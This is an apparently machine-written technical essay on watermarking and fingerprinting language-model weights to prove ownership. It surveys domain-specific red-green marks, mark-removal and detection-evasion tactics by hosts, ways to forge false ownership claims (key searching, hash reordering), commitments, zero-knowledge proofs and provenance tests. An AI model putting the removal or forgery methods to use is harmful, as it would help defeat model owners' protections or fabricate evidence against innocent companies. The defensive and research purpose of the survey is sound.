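The type of text seems to matter most. A programming question is clearly outside mathematics, but a single common word gives almost no indication of subject, so the model may drift towards the kind of text that was marked in training. Health articles also resemble other web pages more than worked mathematical solutions do. A mark in mathematics is weaker to begin with, so there is less of it to leak.

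Sun and colleagues' re-test falls between the two, since their mathematics mark became detectable in answers to general questions only under certain settings. So where a mark can be detected depends on how the model is used as well as how it was trained.

No published test measures how much a French mark leaks into freely generated English text. It might leak less than a healthcare mark, because a single English word is enough to identify the language. But the model's English replies to French questions carry the mark, so it can produce the pattern in English. An owner can check for leakage before release by generating text freely with the marked model and running the pooled test on the output. If the test detects the mark, adding more general text to the training mixture may reduce the leakage, particularly text in the same style as the domain.

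### Whether the host notices the questions

A host who recognises the owner's questions could refuse them or have another model answer them. Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to flag suspicious questions and answers while avoiding false alarms. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of ordinary ones. It flagged none of the French questions and relatively few of the marked answers.

The judge saw one message at a time and was not told what kind of fingerprint to look for. A real host can also see which account sent each message, so a thousand unrelated French questions from a new customer on a mostly English service would stand out even if each question looked innocent. An owner could ask fewer questions, since 50 to 100 sufficed even under the hostile conditions above, or spread them over several weeks.

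Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods can reveal a red-green mark to someone without the key. They argue that these methods work only inside the domain, so the host would have to know it first. This protection depends on how many plausible domains there are, and a host with the weights has unlimited time to examine the major languages and subjects. The marked models also wrote worse French than the originals, so a host who noticed that a model was oddly bad at one major language would have reason to suspect a mark there. The pooled test lets the owner use a weaker mark, which would also be harder to find this way.

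### Refusing the whole domain

A host who knows the domain can refuse every question in it. Gloaguen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method but consider refusing a significant drawback for the host. Nasery and colleagues add that the owner's questions could reveal the domain, particularly if there are many.

How much a host loses by dropping French depends on its customers. A company that sells a general assistant in France and Canada can't drop it, while one that sells a coding tool to American firms would lose little. Refusing every French question while still answering in German and Spanish would also look strange, especially if the owner had recorded in advance that French was the marked domain. The refusals would be some evidence of where the model came from, enough to justify a closer look but not to prove it.

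Instead of refusing French questions, the host could have a different, unmarked model answer them. The threat model assumes that the host has no equally good model for the service as a whole, but a weaker one may be good enough for a small part of the traffic. At the watermark strength used in the main experiments, a host could have replaced the marked 8-billion-parameter Llama with the unmarked 1-billion-parameter one for French with no loss of quality, by the automated judge's scores. This is another argument for a weaker mark, which leaves the marked model's answers good enough that replacing them would make the service worse.

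The domain may not stay secret after the first dispute. An owner who publicly accuses one host will probably have to explain the test, and every other host of the same model then learns which questions to avoid. If the owner also has to disclose the key, those hosts no longer need to estimate it.

Query-key fingerprints face the same problem with each secret question. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested an attacker who had obtained half of the secret examples and trained the model to forget them. With enough training, the model gave none of the leaked answers. Fingerprints that split their signal over more carriers resisted better, because the attacker saw and erased only part of it. By analogy, the owner of a domain-specific mark could add a second mark in another domain, with its own key, and keep it in reserve. The main obstacle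 is that the marks may weaken and partly mix, as they did in the one attempt to give a model several keys, which used four trigger tokens in a small Llama.

Sun and colleagues place the PROSE mark in the structure of each answer's last sentence. They assume that the host may know this general design but has never seen the private templates. Even without the templates, a host who knows the design could alter only the last sentence, whereas the evidence for a red-green mark is spread over the whole text.

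### Proving that a mark can't be removed

The tests so far show only that particular attacks failed. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, tried to prove that every attack of a certain kind must fail. Their mark covers everything the model writes. The final layer of the models they used has one adjustable number per token, called a bias, which is added to the token's logit. The owner adds a small random amount $\Delta_v$ to the bias of every token $v$ and keeps the list of these amounts as the key. Tokens with a positive amount then appear slightly more often. To test a text, the owner adds up the amounts for the set $S$ of distinct tokens in it:

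$$\text{score}=\sum_{v\in S}\Delta_v .$$

For ordinary text the sum should be close to zero, and for marked text it grows with the number of distinct tokens.

The proof treats the biases as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, one for each token in the vocabulary. Marking the model moves the point a short distance in a random direction. To remove the mark, the host has to move the point most of the way back without knowing the direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random step makes little progress in any particular direction. With 50,000 tokens, the progress is typically about 1/224 of the step's length. The host therefore has to take a much longer step than the owner did, which leaves the model far from the original, and the proof equates that distance with poor quality. The owner's change has a length proportional to $\sqrt n$, while a successful removal requires one of order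 $n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is about 57 times as long for 50,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

The proof by Christ and colleagues holds only if, given everything the host knows, the original model is equally likely to lie in any direction from the marked version. A host who has the original weights can subtract them from the marked weights to recover the key. A host with a closely related model may be able to guess the direction much better than chance, just as the attack on the healthcare mark benefited from an unmarked related model.

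For detection from text, the only kind available behind an API, the proof is also limited to hosts who change only the final biases, so it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning or a determined attempt at removal. Christ and colleagues argue informally that a host who could remove the mark by other changes could use the result to learn which biases to alter, but they leave the formal extension to future work. They also acknowledge an earlier result that a sufficiently strong attacker can remove any watermark, so any such proof must assume some limit on the attacker's knowledge.

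The protection was weaker in practice than in theory. The bound on missed detections is useful only for texts with enough distinct tokens, about 125 at a modest strength of 0.3, and most texts in the experiments had fewer than 100. The main attack on the weights added more random noise to the biases of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. When the noise was as large as the mark, the owner still detected more than 80% of texts at strengths of 0.6 and above. With twice as much noise at a strength of 1, the owner detected at least half, but the quality score fell to zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text from a smaller OPT model. A host who studied the model's preferences would do better than one who added random noise.

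*OpenStamp* mainly criticises the mark of Christ and colleagues for favouring the same tokens in every context. The mark therefore resembles a single fixed green list, and earlier work has shown that attackers can work out such lists from text.

### Marks built into one part of the network

*OpenStamp* uses 254 green lists instead of one, and lets the meaning of the preceding text select among them. The owner makes the change in the unembedding layer, the large table of numbers that converts the model's internal state into a logit for each token. Passages with similar meanings select similar lists, so a paraphrase should keep much of the mark. The detector then measures how much more likely a text $x$ of $T$ tokens is under the marked model than under the original:

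$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The table shows the share of individual texts from Llama 2 7B that each mark's detector recognised at a 1% false positive rate. GaussMark adds random noise to selected model weights. The distilled red-green mark is a version of the mark used for French that covers all of the model's output.

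| Mark | After paraphrasing | After instruction tuning, news text | After instruction tuning, answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 90.7% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Christ and colleagues | 72.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| GaussMark | 55.0% | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Distilled red-green | 60.2% | 95.2% | 9.0% |

OpenStamp resisted paraphrasing best. After instruction tuning, it did no better than the older mark on the kind of text that users would request from such a model. On a second model, Mistral 7B, it did worse (45% against 59%). *OpenStamp* also reports a deliberate attempt to remove the marks by fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text. All four marks faded, but OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect.

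A host might instead discard the marked layer and train a new one. When this was tested by training a new layer from scratch with the rest of the model frozen, the perplexity of the model's text rose from 15 to about 350, even after training on 800 million tokens. The simplest form of replacement therefore fails, but the test doesn't rule out other forms.

OpenStamp has two drawbacks for tracing. The owner has to keep the original unembedding layer secret, because anyone who has it can subtract it from the marked one. This rules out models whose original weights are already public. The detector also gives no formal p-value, because its typical score on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. Before accusing a company, an owner would have to estimate the false positive rate on many other models, which the red-green test doesn't require.

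*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) places the mark in certain experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Experts are small sub-networks, and the model uses only a few of its many experts for each token. The owner keeps the identity of the marked experts secret. An attacker fine-tuned two such models on web text for 1,000 steps to try to overwrite them. The owner could still detect the mark in 60% of single texts from one model and 66% from the other, at a false positive rate of about 1%. The corresponding figures were 17% and 19% for a distilled red-green mark, and 39% and 37% for GaussMark. Detection of the new mark fell mostly in the first 500 steps and then levelled off.

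These designs make removal harder, as do two others. *VertMark* reports only a slight loss of detection after a 14-billion-parameter model reworded the answers, and in the tests of SAME by Song and colleagues, stronger suppression of the mark went along with greater damage to the model. None of the comparisons includes a mark confined to one domain. The distilled red-green mark did worst in most of them, but it covered everything the model wrote. The usual removal attack here is fine-tuning on English web text, which would probably do less damage to a mark confined to French. A host who knew the domain would use French text instead, and the longest published test of that is the single pass over WildChat.

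## From a positive test to proof of ownership

Suppose that the pooled test on a company's chatbot gives a score far above the threshold. The owner wants to conclude that the company is using the owner's model without permission. For that conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

1. The owner fixed the key, the domain and the threshold before seeing the chatbot's answers.
2. The answers really came from the chatbot, and they meet the assumptions of the test.
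3. The mark reached the chatbot through copied weights, and not through training on marked text.
4. The owner marked the model before anybody else did.
5. The company's use of the model breaches the licence.

A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a positive result, provided that the owner chose the key in advance and tested suitable text. It doesn't show how the mark got into the model, who put it there first or what the licence allows.

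### Fixing the key in advance

At a false positive rate of 0.001, about one random key in a thousand will produce a match on an unmarked model. A dishonest claimant can save the model's answers and try as many keys on them as they like. With 1,000 independent keys, the probability of at least one match is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

The claimant then presents the successful key without disclosing the other 999. Trying 100 keys in each of ten domains has much the same effect.

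An owner can prove that a key was chosen before the model's release by publishing a dated cryptographic commitment. Before releasing the model, the owner feeds the key, the domain, the threshold and a long random string into a hash function, and publishes the resulting number somewhere that records the date. Nobody can work out the inputs from the number. In a dispute, the owner discloses the inputs, and anyone can hash them to check that they give the same number. Finding different inputs that give the same number is practically impossible, so the owner can't switch keys later.

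A claimant could still publish a thousand commitments and open only the one whose key gives a positive test. The judge therefore needs to know how many commitments the claimant has made. For 1,000 keys, limiting the false positive rate to 0.000001 per key brings the overall rate back to 0.001. This raises the required score from 3.09 to 4.75, which a well-trained mark easily exceeds.

Dates don't help against a claimant who prepares evidence that fits almost any model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with image classifiers. Many ownership tests for such models use a trigger set, a collection of images that only the owner's model and its copies should mislabel in a specific way. Liu and colleagues altered images slightly until several of their own models mislabelled them, because such images often mislead other models too.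 They then sent 100 altered face images to Amazon's Rekognition service, whose model they knew nothing about. It gave the wrong labels they wanted for about 68% of the images, enough to "prove" theft under all five trigger-set methods they tried. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar false claims against three fingerprinting methods.

The equivalent fraud with a red-green mark is to search for a convenient key before committing to one. A claimant could score a sample of ordinary French with a million keys and keep the best, which would score about 4.9 by chance. If half of the distinct word pairs in an innocent chatbot's answers also occur in a sample of the same size, about half of that score carries over to the answers. By this rough calculation, the chatbot would pass the threshold of 3.09 about one time in five. A false-positive limit of $10^{-10}$ raises the threshold to 6.4 and reduces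 that probability to about three in a million.

Liu and colleagues suggest two defences that would also work here. The judge can generate the secret material, which for a red-green mark means drawing the key at random and giving it to the owner before training. Or the judge can run the test on several unrelated models and reject the claim if the test flags them as stolen too. A claimant might study the judge's models and tailor the evidence so that the test doesn't flag them, so Liu and colleagues advise limiting the number of claims or making them expensive.

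Chain & Hash relies on its hashed answers to prevent false claims. Russinovich and colleagues put the probability of guessing all $k$ answers at $256^{-k}$, but their test needs only two matches out of ten. A forger could choose ten questions that an existing model already answers with listed phrases such as "Sure", then keep reordering the answer list, which changes every hash, until two answers match. Each attempt has about a 0.0007 probability of success, so the forger would need about 1,500 attempts on average. A computer can make that many in less than a second, without training a model. A commitment dated before the model's release would stop this, because the forger has to see how the model answers first.

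### Who asks the questions

An owner could run their own marked model and present its answers as the company's, so someone independent has to collect the answers. In *iSeal* (2025), a fingerprinting scheme with encrypted questions, only a third-party judge holds the questions and can send them. Liu and colleagues' judge likewise needs only ordinary API access and can run the test without the company's knowledge. This helps because a company that expected the test could temporarily switch to another model.

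The questions must not contain the watermark, because a model that never trained on watermarked text may repeat phrases from them and falsely test positive. In an example from *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, such a model had an average p-value below $10^{-30}$, which rose to 0.42 when the researchers excluded the repeated phrases.

### Copied weights or copied answers

The same paper shows that a model can pick up a watermark from the text it is fine-tuned on. The researchers had a watermarked Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, fine-tuned the first LLaMA model on mixtures of these and unmarked ones, and looked for the watermark in the fine-tuned model's answers. When they knew which marked texts the developer had collected, the p-value was below $10^{-10}$ even if only 1% of the training data carried the watermark. When they didn't know, about 10%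 of the data had to carry it for the p-value to fall below $10^{-5}$. Each test scored 600,000 tokens and concentrated on contexts likely to have appeared in the marked text.

This route is more likely to work for the French mark because its context is only one token ($k=1$). When the researchers trained on watermarked text alone and scored 30,000 tokens, the typical p-value was about $10^{-44}$ with $k=1$, $10^{-10}$ with $k=2$ and 0.04 with $k=4$. The route may therefore still work, even though Sun and colleagues' red-green mark didn't pass to a distilled model.

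The strength of the signal doesn't show how the mark got into a model. A p-value of $10^{-44}$ corresponds to a score of about 14, whereas the strongest mathematics mark that Sun and colleagues trained directly into a model scored 8.9. A weak mark could come from a heavily fine-tuned copy or from a separate model trained on some marked answers. The owner might object to both, but they are different accusations, and a developer who gathered marked French text from the web may not have known where it came from.

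To tell them apart, the owner needs evidence that carries over when weights are copied but not when a model is trained on ordinary text. The owner could use a few secret questions with fixed answers, since no fingerprint of this kind passed to a distilled model in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Correct answers would point to copied weights, but a missing answer would mean little if the model had been fine-tuned. If a court made the company disclose its weights, an expert could also compare them directly with the owner's, using methods such as HuRef and REEF.

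### Who marked the model first

Someone who copies a marked model can train a mark of their own into it, perhaps in Spanish, for a few dollars. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a second watermark in the sampling software did not disturb the French one, so two trained marks may well coexist too. The copied model would then test positive for both parties. This shows only that both have changed this model or one of its ancestors, or that it has learned a mark from text. Testing an earlier release can settle the order:

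| Model tested | Owner's mark | Copier's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's original release | Present | Absent |
| Copier's model | Present | Present |

Russinovich and colleagues describe how to settle ownership disputes. In their example, one developer publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third fine-tunes the result. The first two developers can both find their fingerprints in the third model. The original developer establishes priority by showing that the second developer's model also contains the original fingerprint. The second developer's claim is still true, because the third model descends from their work, and they may have rights in what they added.

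This requires reliably dated copies of the early models. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the claimant commits in advance to their identity, the model and the secret evidence together. The judge checks that the evidence works on both the claimant's model and the suspect one, that the commitment is valid, and that it predates any commitment by the accused.

A commitment to the key alone would be useless for this purpose. A copier could commit to a key in January, download someone else's model in June, train the mark into it, and later point to the January date. Including a model in the commitment solves this only if it is the right model, because the copier might have registered an unrelated one in January with the same key. The judge should therefore test the January model for the owner's mark. If that model lacks the mark but the one the copier now sells has it, the copier must have acquired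 the mark after January.

### Marks that outsiders can't imitate

The theorem behind the red-green test assumes that the text is independent of the key. Someone who has studied enough marked French could publish new text with the same bias, and a developer who trained on that text might appear to have copied the owner's model. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) calls the ordinary protection against accidental matches soundness, and adds a stronger requirement, unforgeability, which also protects against people who have seen marked text.

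Lin and colleagues use digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The text-generating service divides its output into blocks, signs each block, and hides the signature in the wording of the next. A checker extracts each signature and compares it with the block before it. An ordinary signature would fail after a single change, so they construct one that tolerates a limited number of changed bits. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a forger with realistic computing power can't produce text that passes the check unless most of it closely resembles something the service wrote.

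This gives strong evidence about a text but does little to trace a copied model. Each new answer needs a new signature, and making one requires the secret key. If the owner included the key in the released model or its software, the host could extract it and sign anything. If the owner withheld it, the copied model couldn't sign its answers, so they would fail the check. Lin and colleagues suggest using the method to detect a model that has memorised another model's output, because near-copies of that output would still contain valid signatures. Their guarantee covers substituted bits but not insertions or deletions, and they acknowledge that many removal attempts fall outside it.

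### Showing the result without revealing the key

A court would ordinarily need the key to check a red-green result, and disclosing the key would help other hosts remove the mark. Chain & Hash has the same problem, because the claimant has to present all the questions and the list of answers.

Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025), in *PVMark*, avoid disclosing the key by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works in four steps:

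1. Before release, the owner publishes a commitment to the key.
2. After the test, the owner uses the key to count the green tokens in the suspect model's answers.
3. The owner produces a proof that this count is correct for the committed key.
4. The judge checks the proof and calculates the score from the count and the length of the text.

The proof converts the counting into a long system of equations. Shuffling the whole vocabulary would make this system too large, so Duan and colleagues change how the scheme makes green lists. A hash function gives each token a number based on the current context, and the token is green if its number is in the lowest fraction $\gamma$ of the range. The lists then vary slightly in size, but each pair of context and token gets its colour independently, so the score no longer needs the correction $\beta$. The judge can remove repeated pairs from the text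 before the proof begins.

Duan and colleagues designed this method for watermarks in the sampling software. An owner could probably use the same green lists to train the French mark, but only before release. The proof must hash every scored token, so a pooled test of up to 200,000 tokens would take far more computation than a test of a single answer. Duan and colleagues reduce the computation by combining the proofs for successive stretches of text into one. Their commitment covers only the key, so an owner who wants to show that they had the model first would need a separate commitment to the model.

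The proof hides the key but not the text, so everyone involved can see that the answers are in French. The owner could disguise the domain by having the judge ask the same number of questions in each of 20 languages, then counting the green tokens across all the answers. If only the French answers carry the mark, the score falls by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. A French score of 30 would become 6.7, which is still a clear match. Asking 20,000 questions would cost about $4. The accused company would learn only that at least one of the 20 languages carries a mark. Using different lists of languages in several disputes could narrow it down, so the owner should use the same list each time.

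Another zero-knowledge method, ZKROWNN, keeps the trigger itself secret. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that it proves a neural network responds to a secret input with the owner's signature. Creating the proof requires the network's weights, because the proof has to reproduce the network's calculations. The owner would not have the weights of a model behind another company's API.

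### Tests that need no mark

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* points out that an owner who has already released an unmarked model can't add a mark to the copies in circulation. They can only look for natural similarities between their model and a suspected copy. But unrelated models can also be similar, because they share a lot of public knowledge and may answer the same question identically.

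Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, try to give such comparisons a statistical guarantee. They send the same prompts to a suspect model and a pool of candidate ancestors, then measure how much each candidate's outputs differ from the suspect's. Let $\mu_i$ be the average difference for candidate $i$. The test initially assumes that $\mu_i=\mu_j$ for every pair of candidates, so that none is closer to the suspect than the rest.

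To test this, the program shuffles the measured differences among the candidates many times and checks how often the closest candidate looks as close as it really did. If this happens in no more than a share $\alpha$ of the shuffles, the program moves the closest candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the remaining ones. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out. If $\mathcal M^*$ is the set of true ancestors in the pool and $\hat{\mathcal M}$ the resulting list, the guarantee is

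$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\Pr\big(\mathcal M^*\subseteq\hat{\mathcal M}\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. With $\alpha=0.05$ and enough prompts, the list should include every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time.

The formula above limits the probability of missing a true ancestor, whereas the red-green test limits the probability of flagging an unmarked model. A list can therefore satisfy the formula and still contain models that are not ancestors. Qiu and colleagues show that the shuffling test rarely flags any model when all candidates are equally distant from the suspect. But unrelated models often aren't equally distant, because some share training data or come from the same family. Qiu and colleagues also note that larger pools contain more models that resemble the true ancestor.

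Their results are nevertheless good. They tested 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters, using 100,000 unfinished sentences as prompts. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the list included both of them 96% of the time and had 2.1 entries on average. This makes the method useful for choosing which models to investigate further, including those released without a mark. A host may notice 100,000 prompts, but each needs only a short reply.

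Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score" for an accused developer. The score averaged above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor and close to zero when it did. A high score means only that the test found no candidate unusually close, which could also happen because the true ancestor was missing from the pool or there were too few prompts. A developer therefore shouldn't present 0.85 as an 85% probability of innocence.

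### From descent to breach

Even conclusive proof that one model descends from another doesn't show that anyone used it without permission. *SEAL* (2025), which describes a watermark stored in a model's internal representations, criticises fingerprints for being unable to distinguish a legitimate deployment from a stolen copy. A French mark that is identical in every download has the same limitation. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, was built on Kimi K2.5, but an authorised partnership covered its use. An owner has to compare the company's conduct with the licence for that release and check whether the company obtained rights through an intermediary.

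Gloaguen and colleagues concede that someone could add a mark to a model they don't own and then claim the model. But they argue that a mark alone would not establish ownership in a legal or contractual dispute, which typically requires further evidence such as records of training data, computing logs or electricity bills. An honest owner would have to meet the same standard. They also note that it is unsettled whether courts will enforce these licences at all.

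The public evidence in the disputes over Llama3-V, Composer 2 and Solar Open 100B did not include a watermark test, and Mistral did not say whether the watermark in its leaked model was useful. A positive French-language watermark test could give an owner grounds to ask a court for a company's weights and training records. These would be better evidence of copying than the test.

An owner who supplies weights privately can also train a different key into each customer's copy to help establish who had permission. A match would then identify the copy as well as the model. With 1,000 customers, the owner would test 1,000 keys on every suspect model, so a match on any one key would need a p-value below 0.000001. A match would still not show whether the customer, an employee or an intruder had passed the copy on.
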